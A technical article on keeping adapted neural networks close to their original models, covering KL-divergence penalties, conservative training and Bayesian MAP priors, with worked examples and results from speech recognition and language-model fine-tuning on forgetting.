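# Regularising neural-network adaptation towards the original model: KL penalties, Bayesian priors and their limits against forgetting

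## Adapting a trained network and measuring how far it has moved

Regularisation towards the original model is a family of methods for training a neural network further while keeping it close to its starting state. Engineers usually take a network already trained on a large body of data and adapt it to a particular speaker, a field such as law, or a style of answer that users prefer, rather than build a new one from scratch. The new data are usually scarce. Bell, Fainberg and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition*, describe the typical case in speech as altering a large, complex model with very little data from the target speaker or setting.

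A trained network can overfit during adaptation, learning the peculiarities of the new examples instead of the pattern behind them. It can also forget, losing abilities the original model had. One remedy is to add a term to the training objective that grows as the adapted model moves away from the original. How well this works depends a good deal on how that distance is measured.

### What further training does to a network

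The networks discussed here output probabilities. Given the start of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and these probabilities sum to one. Below, p0 is the original model's probability distribution and p is the adapted model's.

Training usually minimises cross-entropy. The loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, so it is 0.01 when that probability is 99 percent, 0.69 at 50 percent and 4.6 at 1 percent. An optimiser then adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, to lower the average loss. This loss measures performance only on the training examples, not on anything else the network can do.

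With few training examples, memorising them eventually becomes the easiest way to lower the loss. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) reports training 11.5 million weights on a few hundred competition mathematics problems. The loss on those problems fell almost to zero over 1,000 steps. On problems held back from training, it reached its minimum of 0.374 at step 200, then climbed to 0.826.

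A model's score on its new task does not always reveal forgetting. In the experiments of *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training for more than about two passes through the data worsened held-out loss and general instruction-following, but the judged score on the trained task held steady. One of the steep declines was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight, compared with 0.78 for the untuned 8B base. The paper attributes most of the loss of instruction-following across its runs to fine-tuning itself, but in this run the repeated passes caused most of the drop.

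Why should learning something new remove something old? Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, give an answer that needs almost no machinery. Picture a model whose outputs fall into two separate groups, old behaviour and new behaviour, and suppose that it already reproduces each group perfectly. It puts a share β of its probability on the old group. Now train it on new examples only. Each of them gets 1 − β times the probability it would get from a model with no old behaviour, so the loss carries an extra

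ln( 1 / (1 − β) ).

The extra loss is 0.69 at β = 0.5 and 0.11 at β = 0.1, and it reaches zero only at β = 0. Training therefore pushes the old share to zero, even though the model had nothing left to learn about either group.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this case a caricature, and it does leave out the prompt. A real model could in principle keep its old behaviour for old prompts and use the new behaviour for new ones. In practice, the two are linked because the same weights produce both. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the direction in which new training pushes each weight with the direction that would preserve old ability, and found that the two conflicted for 50 to 75 percent of weights. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares three rival accounts of what this conflict consists of for factual knowledge: a general shift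 towards answering regardless of what the model knows, a shortage of storage, and interference between facts with similar internal representations. Its evidence favours interference.

### Fixed answers and sampled answers

Two kinds of further training are common in this literature. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the network trains on fixed example answers, written by people or by another model, using the cross-entropy loss just described. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) identifies two differences between the losses. RL uses answers sampled from the current model (on-policy training), whereas SFT uses answers from an outside source. RL also trains the model away from answers that score badly, and SFT has no equivalent. SFT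 can therefore push the model towards outputs that the original model would almost never have produced, while RL mostly reweights outputs that the current model already produces occasionally. However, RL can reinforce bad answers if the reward function scores them highly.

### Distance in weights and distance in outputs

How far a network has moved can be measured in its weights or its outputs. Measuring it in the weights means summing the squared differences between the new and old values, perhaps counting some weights more than others. Bayesian priors centred on the original weights lead to penalties of this sort. Measuring it in the outputs means comparing what both models produce from the same inputs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) calls the corresponding penalties weight regularisation and function regularisation.

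The two distances can differ greatly. For example, a single neuron that computes a × max(0, w × x) gives the same output for every x if w changes from 1 to 10 and a changes from 1 to 0.1, even though the weights have moved a long way. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out the general rule behind this example, and also a second rule, that reordering the neurons within a layer, each with its own connections, leaves the function unchanged.

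The opposite mismatch, in which a tiny change to the weights causes a large change in behaviour, is more alarming. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set one weight of the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B to zero. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell from 80.3 to 25.6 percent, about the level of random guessing. Earlier work had located that weight by the spike of internal activity it causes. In five other models they chose weights by size alone, and zeroing those had no measurable effect, so a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Because the Mistral-7B weight was zeroed by hand rather than changed by training, the result shows how severe the mismatch can be but gives little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary adaptation.

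*Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) tracked an image classifier during ordinary training and recorded how far it moved in both weights and outputs. From one epoch to the next, larger changes in the weights went with smaller changes in the outputs for most of training. Measured from the starting point, the two distances rose together, although the ratio between them drifted. Adaptation penalties also use distance from the starting point, so this result gives some support to penalising weight changes, but the network in this experiment started from random weights rather than trained ones.

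Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* that, because of symmetries among the weights, their exact values "do not really matter" and a penalty should act directly on outputs.

They also concede that, before their own method, penalties on outputs had not consistently beaten penalties on weights. A weight penalty needs no inputs, only a stored copy of the old weights. An output penalty directly constrains the network only on the inputs used to compute it.

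### KL divergence and its two directions

For outputs that are probabilities, the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero only when two distributions are equal, and it depends on which of them comes first:

forward KL: KL(p0 || p) = Σ p0(y) × ln( p0(y) / p(y) )

reverse KL: KL(p || p0) = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / p0(y) )

The sums run over all possible outputs y, and natural logarithms give a result in units called nats. Suppose that the original model splits its probability evenly between two answers, (0.5, 0.5), and that the adapted model has nearly abandoned the second, (0.99, 0.01). Then

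forward KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 ≈ 1.61 nats

reverse KL = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 ≈ 0.64 nats

The two directions give different values because they average over different outputs. Forward KL averages over the original model's outputs. The second answer made up half of these, so its near-disappearance raises forward KL sharply. Reverse KL averages over the adapted model's outputs, where the second answer is too rare to contribute much. If the adapted model cuts the second answer's probability to 0.0001, forward KL rises to 3.91, while reverse KL rises only to 0.69, close to its maximum in this example. If the two models are swapped, so that the adapted one spreads probability onto an answer the original gave little, the figures swap too. Forward KL therefore penalises dropping old outputs, while reverse KL penalises adopting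 outputs that were improbable under the original model.

Confusingly, "forward KL" can also refer to a different divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT as minimising a forward KL, because average cross-entropy equals a KL divergence plus a constant that training cannot change. That divergence is measured from an ideal model for the new task to the adapted model, so minimising it pulls the adapted model towards the new task, whereas minimising forward KL from the original model pulls it back towards the original.

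### The general form of the penalty

Nearly all the methods in this family fit one template:

total loss = new-task loss + penalty weight × distance from the original model

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero and has no effect until the adapted model moves away from the original.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models on a small synthetic dataset, with a KL term added to the cross-entropy to limit forgetting. The term is a reverse KL divergence on the model's outputs, computed at each update on 100 random sentences from a pool of 10,000. The pool comes from Wikipedia and a corpus of books, so the penalty applies to general text rather than the new examples. A factor λ sets the penalty's weight against the new task. A different distance, direction, set of inputs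 or weight would change what the model keeps. Replay, a related technique, adds old material to the training data.

### How researchers measure forgetting

The basic way to measure forgetting is to test the model on older tasks before and after adaptation. Chen and colleagues use two measures: gain, the rise in accuracy on the new task, and drop, the average fall in accuracy on the others. Neither means much alone, since a model that has barely trained will also have a small drop.

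Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models under different settings, such as the learning rate, and plotted each model's performance on the new task (horizontal axis) against its performance on older benchmarks (vertical axis). The upper right edge of the plotted points is the Pareto frontier, which consists of the runs that no other run beats on the new task without forgetting more. When the new task was mathematics, the frontier for SFT fell steeply, and even small gains came with a considerable loss of older ability.

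This plot gives a fair test of any penalty, which is whether it moves the frontier outward to combinations that were out of reach before. It is easy to reduce forgetting by giving up new-task accuracy along the old frontier. Chen and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate also reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then never reached the same new-task accuracy, even with more passes through the data.

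Average scores can hide forgetting, however, because a model that loses ten facts and learns ten others scores the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, instead compare answers to each question. They count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before post-training and incorrectly afterwards, and as a gain if the reverse happened. They also subtract the changes expected from chance, since two models guessing independently on two-option questions would appear to show 25 percent forgetting even though neither knew the answers.

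Even a careful count does not establish that a model has lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues note that their measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) demonstrates this possibility in a controlled setting. Models trained only on new facts lost their recall of old ones, then recovered much of it as the same training continued without replay, before recall declined again more slowly. A test at the low point would have overstated how much knowledge the models had lost.

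*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting broadly, as any systematic drift from the original model that harms its abilities, default behaviour or reliability in carrying out instructions. The suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks in three groups. CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, WILL covers what it does by default (how readily it answers, at what length), and HOW covers whether it keeps to formats, uses tools correctly and stays consistent over several turns. All results are percentage changes from the original model's score.

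Their opening example is an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model whose multilingual robustness fell by 16.4 percent after further training on legal data. The usual checks showed no forgetting. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 0.4 percent, and its IFEval score rose by 0.7 percent.

Across seven models and two fields, law and medicine, SFT on instructions and answers did the most harm. Training on pairs of better and worse answers did much less. In a matched comparison, its average forgetting was 2.7 percent, against 12.7 percent for SFT. After legal SFT, Gemma models complied with underspecified requests 54.9 percent less and their answers were 39.3 percent less verbose, while the handling of long documents stayed largely stable across model families. Some readers may prefer shorter answers, and Thede and colleagues accept that some of these changes are trade-offs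 that suit some applications but not others.

They also tried moving the adapted models back towards the originals by blending the two sets of weights. The further back the models moved, the less they forgot and the more of their improvement in the legal domain they lost.

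## The KL penalty in supervised adaptation

Training a speech recognition network further on a few minutes of one person's speech can make it noticeably better at recognising that person's speech, but it easily overfits to so little audio. *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2013) addresses this by penalising the adapted network when its outputs move away from those of the original. The penalty is a forward KL divergence computed on the adaptation audio.

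Recognisers of that period combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical model of how sounds follow one another. Software cut the audio into frames, typically one every hundredth of a second. For each frame, the network assigned a probability to each of thousands of senones, which are fragments of speech sounds as they occur among particular neighbouring sounds. To label the training data, engineers used an existing recogniser to align a transcript with the audio, which gave each frame one correct senone. Five minutes of speech yielded 30,000 labelled frames, but from a limited selection of words, and many senones might never occur.

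### The penalty as a change of targets

Write l(y) for the label, which is 1 for the correct senone and 0 for all others. Yu and colleagues combine the usual cross-entropy with the forward KL divergence, using a penalty weight ρ between 0 and 1. For one frame:

loss = (1 − ρ) × [ −Σ l(y) × ln p(y) ] + ρ × Σ p0(y) × ln( p0(y) / p(y) )

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the second term splits into two:

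ρ × Σ p0(y) × ln p0(y) − ρ × Σ p0(y) × ln p(y)

The first of these contains only the original model. That model is frozen, so the term is a constant and has no influence on training. Collecting what remains gives

loss = −Σ [ (1 − ρ) × l(y) + ρ × p0(y) ] × ln p(y) + constant

Training with the KL penalty is ordinary cross-entropy training with the target changed from the label alone to (1 − ρ) times the label plus ρ times the original model's output.

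Suppose there are three classes, the label is class 2, the original model's output is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and ρ is 0.25. The blended target is then

class 1: 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15

class 2: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.825

class 3: 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025

The original model wrongly preferred class 1. Training on this target still corrects that error, but it moves the probability of the correct class towards 0.825 rather than 1. Class 1 also remains six times as likely as class 3, so the adapted model keeps the original's estimate of which wrong answers are plausible.

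Early in training, the penalty has almost the same effect as a smaller learning rate. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores from which the network computes its probabilities is the output minus the target. On the first step, this is (0.45, −0.525, 0.075) with the blended target, which is 0.75 times the gradient of (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) with the plain label. The effects differ later, because the gradient with the blended target shrinks to zero as the probability of the labelled class approaches 0.825, while the plain label keeps pushing that probability towards 1.

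In the earlier general template, where the new-task loss has a weight of one, ρ corresponds to a penalty weight of ρ / (1 − ρ). A ρ of 0.25 gives a penalty weight of one third, and a ρ of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. Several later papers write α instead of ρ.

Falavigna, Matassoni and colleagues (2016) note in *DNN Adaptation by Automatic Quality Estimation of ASR Hypotheses* that the method works with any standard training software, without modification, because only the targets change. In the same year as Yu and colleagues, Liao instead penalised the squared distance from the original weights and found little gain from adaptation in the largest networks. Other speech researchers derived weight penalties from a prior over the weights, an approach called MAP adaptation.

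### Gains for the new speaker

Speech researchers measure performance by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. They usually report relative reductions, so a 30 percent reduction lowers an error rate of 20 percent to 14 percent.

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on Xbox voice search, dictated text messages, telephone conversations and lectures. They adapted the recogniser using either correct transcripts (supervised) or its own output (unsupervised). Adaptation reduced errors by 2 to 30 percent compared with a strong recogniser trained on many speakers.

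In later work on message dictation, the gain grew with the amount of data from the speaker. Huang and Gong (2015), in *Regularized sequence-level deep neural network model adaptation*, report that the penalised method reduced errors by 11.87 percent with 25 utterances and by 20.18 percent with 100. Adding the penalty to a training objective computed over whole utterances rather than single frames raised the reductions to 13.72 and 23.18 percent. When they adapted to an accent with 1,000 utterances, the frame-level method reduced errors by 15.98 percent and the utterance-level method by 18.74 percent. Huang and Gong call regularisation "critical" for both methods.

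The survey by Bell and colleagues pools results from 47 studies. Plain cross-entropy adaptation reduced errors by 8.7 percent on average, and adaptation with the KL penalty reduced them by 14.8 percent. This suggests that the penalty helps, but the two averages come from different sets of experiments. Studies that used the penalty may also have had more data or a larger mismatch to correct.

These averages do not measure performance outside the adaptation conditions. The penalty compares the two models only on the adaptation audio. If all of that audio came from a single lecture, the network could adapt to the room and microphone as well as the voice, and the penalty would not directly protect its recognition of the same person elsewhere. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) describes the same limitation in language models, where a penalty computed on translation data does not constrain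 the model's outputs on other prompts.

### Small data sets and unreliable labels

Falavigna and colleagues expect the best value of ρ to be close to 0 when the adaptation set is large and its transcripts are correct, and to rise when the set is small or the transcripts contain errors. Much of what the network learns from a small set is accidental, and some of what it learns from wrong labels is false. If the label in the worked example were wrong and class 1 were the right answer, plain training would push the probability of class 1 to zero. The blended target keeps it at 0.15 when ρ is 0.25, and at 0.42 when ρ is 0.7.

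They tested this on sentences read aloud on buses, in cafes, in pedestrian areas and at street junctions. They adapted the network to four speakers and tested it on four others in the same kinds of noise. With correct transcripts, the best ρ lay between the two extremes and lowered the error rate by about one percentage point. The benefit carried over to the new speakers, perhaps because the kinds of noise were the same.

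Removing the KL penalty (setting ρ to 0) substantially hurt performance when the network received standard audio features, whether or not the transcripts were correct. When the features had already been normalised for each speaker, removing the penalty did no significant harm with correct transcripts, but the network overfitted again with automatic ones. Transcription errors therefore seem to have much the same effect as a mismatch in the audio.

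Falavigna and colleagues then let the penalty weight vary from sentence to sentence:

ρ for a sentence = β + (1 − β) × predicted word error rate of its transcript

The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets a minimum penalty, which applies even when the transcript appears perfect. They used this formula in a harder setting, adapting the recogniser to the recordings it had to transcribe, with its own first attempt as the transcript. A fixed weight lowered the error rate from 15.4 to 14.5 percent. The varying weight lowered it to 14.4 percent, or 14.3 when they used the true error rates instead of the predicted ones. Discarding the sentences with the worst predicted transcripts helped much more than fine control of the penalty, bringing the rate down to 13.6 percent. In this setting the choice of ρ hardly mattered between 0 and 0.7, and results worsened only above that.

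### Conservative training

Seven years earlier, *Adaptation of Hybrid ANN/HMM Models using Linear Hidden Transformations and Conservative Training* (Gemello, Mana and colleagues, 2006) also mixed labels with the original model's outputs, to deal with sounds that never occur in the new data. A standard label is 0 for every class except the correct one, so an absent class has a target of 0 on every frame. Training then steadily removes the network's ability to recognise that sound, although the data give no reason to remove it.

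Conservative training changes the targets according to three rules:

- A class absent from the adaptation data keeps the probability the original model gave it.
- The correct class gets 1 minus the total held by the absent classes.
- Every other class gets 0.

If the original output is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the label is class 2 and class 3 is the absent class, conservative training sets the target to (0, 0.9, 0.1). Under the KL penalty with ρ at 0.25, the target for class 3 is 0.025, a quarter of its original probability. The KL penalty limits how far the probabilities of absent sounds fall, but it still trains them downwards on every frame, whereas conservative training keeps their targets at the original values.

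That protection can also preserve the original model's mistakes. If class 1 were the absent one, the target would be (0.6, 0.4, 0), and training would keep the model's error on that frame. The KL penalty would preserve it only with ρ above about 0.77.

Albesano, Gemello and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptation of Artificial Neural Networks Avoiding Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate conservative training with a small network that sorts points on a plane into 16 rectangular regions. The network initially classified 95.9 percent of points correctly. They then moved the border between two neighbouring regions and adapted the network with examples from only those two. Accuracy over all 16 regions fell to 83.1 percent because borders shifted across the whole plane. With conservative training, accuracy was 89.8 percent. Replaying stored training points from near the borders of the other regions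 gave 96.8 percent, and replaying only 512 representative points, 1.28 percent of the original training set, gave 94.1 percent.

They also adapted an Italian telephone recogniser to three narrow tasks by training only an extra linear layer inserted after a hidden layer. They then tested it on general speech with a large vocabulary, on which the original model's error rate was 29.3 percent.

| Adapted to | New task: original model | New task: plain adaptation | New task: conservative training | General speech: plain adaptation | General speech: conservative training |
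|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town names | 14.6 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| 30 command words | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 63.7 | 45.3 |
| Digits spoken in cars | 24.0 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 152.1 | 44.2 |

*Word error rates in percent, from Albesano and colleagues. Rates can exceed 100 because extra words count as errors.*

After plain adaptation to digits, the recogniser was useless for general speech. Conservative training restored most of that ability but raised the error rate on digits by 0.6 points. The increase depended on which weights were adapted. When a linear layer at the network's input was adapted instead, conservative training raised the error rate on digits from 11.0 to 15.3 percent.

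Conservative training made no difference with the town names, presumably because the 9,325 names covered most Italian sounds and left few missing classes to protect. Recognition of general speech still got much worse. Missing classes are therefore only one cause of forgetting, and a remedy aimed at them does not address the others.

Protecting the original outputs can also help with the new task. Gemello and colleagues adapted recognisers to eight English speakers, using 40 utterances from each, with few sounds missing. In one configuration, the error rate rose from 13.4 to 14.2 percent with plain adaptation of the input layer but fell to 11.8 percent with conservative training. They think conservative training stopped the network from learning the accidental frequencies of sounds in a small sample.

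### Recognisers that output letters or words

From about 2015, speech researchers increasingly moved to end-to-end recognisers, in which a single network turns audio directly into text. One type uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each time step, the network gives a probability to every letter or word and to a blank symbol, and the loss adds up the probabilities of all the alignments that would produce the correct transcript. No time step has a single correct label to blend with the original model's output, so the KL penalty remains a separate term in the loss.

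Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Speaker Adaptation for End-to-End CTC Models*, added a KL penalty when adapting speech recognisers trained on about 3,400 hours of requests to Microsoft's Cortana assistant. The table gives their results, averaged over seven speakers, for a model that outputs letters and was adapted using correct transcripts, with all layers free to change. Before adaptation, the model's error rate was 28.44 percent.

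| Penalty | 10 utterances per speaker | 50 utterances | 200 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.79 | 27.47 | 25.15 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 28.36 | 27.53 | 26.09 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 28.18 | 27.60 | 26.85 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 28.17 | 28.03 | 27.65 |

*Word error rates in percent, from Li and colleagues.*

With 10 utterances, the penalty turned a small loss into a small gain. With 200, every increase in ρ made the result worse, and at 0.8 the model lost about three quarters of the improvement it could have had. On a larger test of 50 speakers, the best settings reduced errors by 12.3 percent in supervised adaptation, which uses correct transcripts, and by only 1.6 percent in unsupervised adaptation.

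Restricting which layers could change sometimes worked as well as the penalty. For a model whose outputs mixed whole words with word fragments, adapting on 200 utterances without the penalty lowered the error rate only from 16.76 to 16.63 percent. Adding the penalty with ρ = 0.2 lowered it to 15.73 percent, and freezing the output layer without the penalty lowered it to 15.48 percent.

The KL penalty's weakness with absent classes shows up in models that output whole words. The model Li and colleagues adapted had about 27,000 possible words, of which 200 utterances contain at most some 3,000. Training tends to raise the probabilities of the words in the sample and push the rest towards zero, and the penalty only reduces this effect. Li and colleagues therefore trained the network on a second task, predicting letters, because nearly all letters occur even in a small sample. With 200 utterances,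 this lowered the error rate to 15.38 percent, against 15.86 percent for KL-based adaptation, which worked best with no penalty. Without correct transcripts the gap was wider, at 16.17 percent against 17.01.

These experiments tested the adapted models only on the speakers they had adapted to. They therefore show how much the penalty reduced accuracy on those speakers, but not whether it preserved the original model's accuracy on others.

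In *Fast and Accurate Factorized Neural Transducer for Text Adaption*, Zhao, Xue and colleagues (2022) adapted a speech recogniser with a separate component that predicts the next word fragment from the preceding text, which lets engineers adapt the recogniser with text alone. They trained that component on 18.7 million words of text from Librispeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and penalised the KL divergence between its old and new predictions. Read literally, their formula is a reverse KL, because it lists the adapted model first. They then tested the recogniser on both Librispeech and a general set that included dictation, conversation and call-centre recordings.

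| | Before adaptation | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librispeech | 8.44 | 7.17 | 7.17 | 7.25 | 7.33 |
| General set | 11.01 | 12.78 | 11.69 | 11.52 | 11.40 |

*Word error rates in percent, from Zhao and colleagues. The weights here multiply the penalty alone, as in the general template.*

The smallest weight reduced the damage to general recognition by about 60 percent, with no measurable loss on Librispeech. A weight of 0.3 reduced the damage by nearly 80 percent, but also reduced the gain on Librispeech by about an eighth. The penalty protected general recognition even though it used only the new data, probably because that data was so plentiful and varied. Millions of words from books overlap heavily with general English, so keeping the model's predictions close to the original on the books also keeps them close on general English. A single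 lecture recording would contain no comparable information about speech in other rooms.

### Whisper and other recent recognisers

Much recent adaptation work starts from Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio in many languages. Engineers often adapt it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (2026) describes penalties that keep the model close to the original as earlier work on speaker adaptation, and lists low-rank updates among the most closely related methods.

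Even a small correction to a model can cause severe forgetting. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Factorization for Robust Model Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA lowered Whisper's error rate on new material from 52.8 to 34.65 percent, but raised its average error rate on earlier test sets from 11.06 to 33.78 percent. The paper proposes a prior over the adapter's weights rather than a penalty on outputs. *Unified Gradient Projection* (2026) also found severe forgetting when all of Whisper's weights were trained. Its method, which relies on replay, reduced forgetting to nearly zero on the largest model.

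Forgetting is not inevitable, however. *Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?* (2026) adapted a small Whisper model from recorded talks to company earnings calls. Recognition of held-out financial speech improved during training with or without a penalty, and the paper advises checking how similar two tasks are before adding a penalty. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin, because a test on financial speech does not measure whether the model got worse at other kinds of speech.

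The output penalty is still used under other names. *A Study on Regularization-Based Continual Learning Methods for Indic ASR* (2025) calls it Learning without Forgetting, and uses the same (1 − ρ) and ρ weighting to keep recognisers of Indian languages close to their frozen predecessors on each new language's data. *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning* (2026) lists the penalty separately from knowledge distillation, which in that paper also trains on stored old examples.

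Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, used distillation from the unadapted model while training Whisper to turn Swiss German speech into Standard German text. In early runs, the model improved for about one pass through the data, then began to invent text and repeat itself. Distillation with a weight of 0.7 stopped both, with no invented text in any of the 5,750 test utterances. The error rate fell from the original model's 28.56 percent to 27.50 percent but did not fall much further.

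A later run dropped distillation and instead cut the factor that scales LoRA's correction from 2.0 to 0.2. That also eliminated the invented text, and the error rate fell to 26.28 percent. Akeret concludes that the smaller scaling is the simpler and more effective fix. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling, because the later run also used 1,011 hours of audio instead of 608, a larger adapter, bigger batches and label smoothing. Label smoothing blends each label with a uniform distribution, whereas the KL penalty blends it with the original model's output.

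## Bayesian priors centred on the original weights

A KL penalty keeps the adapted network's outputs close to the original's on some chosen inputs, whereas a Bayesian prior keeps the weights close. The prior is centred on the original weights, and its width sets how far each weight can plausibly move. Training finds the weights that best fit both the prior and the new data. This approach, called maximum a posteriori (MAP) adaptation, is older than modern neural speech recognition. Bell and colleagues trace it to the mid-1990s, when speech recognisers modelled sounds with mixtures of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

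### From Bayes' rule to a quadratic penalty

Write θ for the weights and D for the new data. Bayes' rule is

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

Here p(θ) is the prior, and p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the new data. The left-hand side is the posterior, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights is once the new data are in. The MAP estimate is the setting with the highest posterior. Taking negative logarithms turns the products into sums:

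−ln p(θ | D) = −ln p(D | θ) − ln p(θ) + constant

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the new examples. The second depends on the shape of the prior. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean θ0 (its original value) and variance s², then

−ln p(θ) = Σ (θi − θ0i)² / (2s²) + constant

MAP adaptation is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the squared change in each weight. The narrower the prior, the stronger the penalty.

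Take a single weight with an original value of 0 and a prior variance of 0.1. Each new example is a noisy measurement of the weight's best new value, with a noise variance of 1, and n of these measurements average 2. Up to a constant, the quantity to minimise is

n × (θ − 2)² / 2 + θ² / (2 × 0.1)

Its slope is n(θ − 2) + 10θ, which is zero at

θ = 2n / (n + 10)

The estimate is 0.67 after 5 examples and 1.82 after 100. The prior has the same effect as ten extra measurements of 0. Liao's *Speaker Adaptation of Context Dependent Deep Neural Networks* gives the formula from the older recognisers, which works the same way. It averages the new frames of speech with τ imaginary frames at the old value. In this example, τ is 10.

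### Why a fixed prior fades

As the number of measurements n grows, the estimate approaches 2 however narrow the prior. This works well for preventing overfitting, because a larger set of new data needs less correction. The standard error of the average falls from 0.45 with 5 measurements to 0.1 with 100.

A general bound on overfitting behaves similarly. Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, use it to motivate freezing parts of a network during adaptation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on unseen data exceeds the error on the N training examples by at most

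√( (K + ln(N/δ)) / (2N) )

where K is the KL divergence between the distribution over weights after training and a prior around the pretrained weights. Moving away from the prior loosens the bound, but by less and less as N grows. The bound covers only unseen data from the same source as the training examples, so it gives no guarantee for older tasks.

*Memory-based Parameter Adaptation* (Sprechmann, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2018) uses a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights only to limit overfitting. For each test input, the system retrieves the most similar stored examples, adapts part of the network to them, produces an answer and then discards the changes, so forgetting does not arise.

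When the changes are permanent, it is a problem that the prior's influence shrinks as examples are added. Suppose an old task works only while the weight stays below 1. That limit does not depend on the number of new examples, but the estimate reaches 1 at ten examples and keeps rising. The extra examples contain no information about the old task, yet they weaken the prior that protects it.

There are two ways to keep the protection in place. One is to average the loss over examples instead of summing it, as training code commonly does. With a fixed penalty weight λ, the estimate is then 2 / (1 + λ) for every n, which is equivalent to narrowing the prior as data arrive. The other is to give the prior the full weight of the old data. If the original value of 0 had come from a million examples, it would take a million new ones to move the estimate to 1.

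### The same strength for every weight

The simplest prior has one variance for all weights. Liao used it in 2013 to adapt a small recogniser to a single speaker, who supplied about 1,500 words each for adaptation and testing. The original model's error rate on the test words was 15.0 percent. Without the prior, it fell to 11.9 percent after one pass through the adaptation speech but rose to 14.8 percent after 100 passes, when the error rate on the adaptation speech was only 2.8 percent. With the prior, the test error rate was 11.7 percent after one pass and 11.9 percent after 100.

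The penalty prevented nearly all of the overfitting, although stopping after one pass would have worked almost as well. Image-recognition researchers took up the same penalty in 2018 under the name L2-SP (SP for "starting point").

### Widths estimated from other speakers

An equal penalty treats every weight as equally likely to need changing. Huang, Siniscalchi and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum a Posteriori Adaptation of Network Parameters in Deep Models*, estimated a separate width for each weight. They inserted a linear layer with 216 inputs and 216 outputs just before a recogniser's output layer, and adapted it separately to each speaker in the original training set. Across speakers, the values of the weights roughly followed a bell curve. The mean μ and variance σ² of each weight then gave the penalty:

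(λ/2) × Σ (wi − μi)² / σi²

The less a weight varied between speakers, the more this prior penalises changing it for a new speaker. Strictly speaking, the prior is centred on the average of the speakers' adapted weights rather than on the original model's.

They tested the method on eight speakers reading from the Wall Street Journal. The unadapted recogniser had an error rate of 8.84 percent.

| Adaptation sentences per speaker | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
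|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 8.59 | 8.52 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| With prior | 8.54 | 8.52 | 8.12 | 7.92 |

*Word error rates in percent, from Huang and colleagues.*

The prior helped most with 40 sentences and hardly at all with 5 or 10, whereas in the one-weight example it matters most when data are scarcest. Plain adaptation on 5 sentences still lowered the error rate, so there may have been little overfitting for the prior to prevent. Huang and colleagues also tried a hierarchical prior, which pulls the output weights of related sounds towards a shared average. It lowered the error rates for 5 and 10 sentences to 8.48 and 8.45 percent, but such differences mean little on 320 test sentences.

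With 40 sentences, a KL penalty on the same layer gave an error rate of 8.15 percent, compared with 7.92 percent for the prior. When a layer at the network's input was adapted instead, the KL penalty gave a slightly lower error rate than the prior, 8.06 percent against 8.13. Neither penalty was consistently better, and all these tests measured accuracy only on the new speaker.

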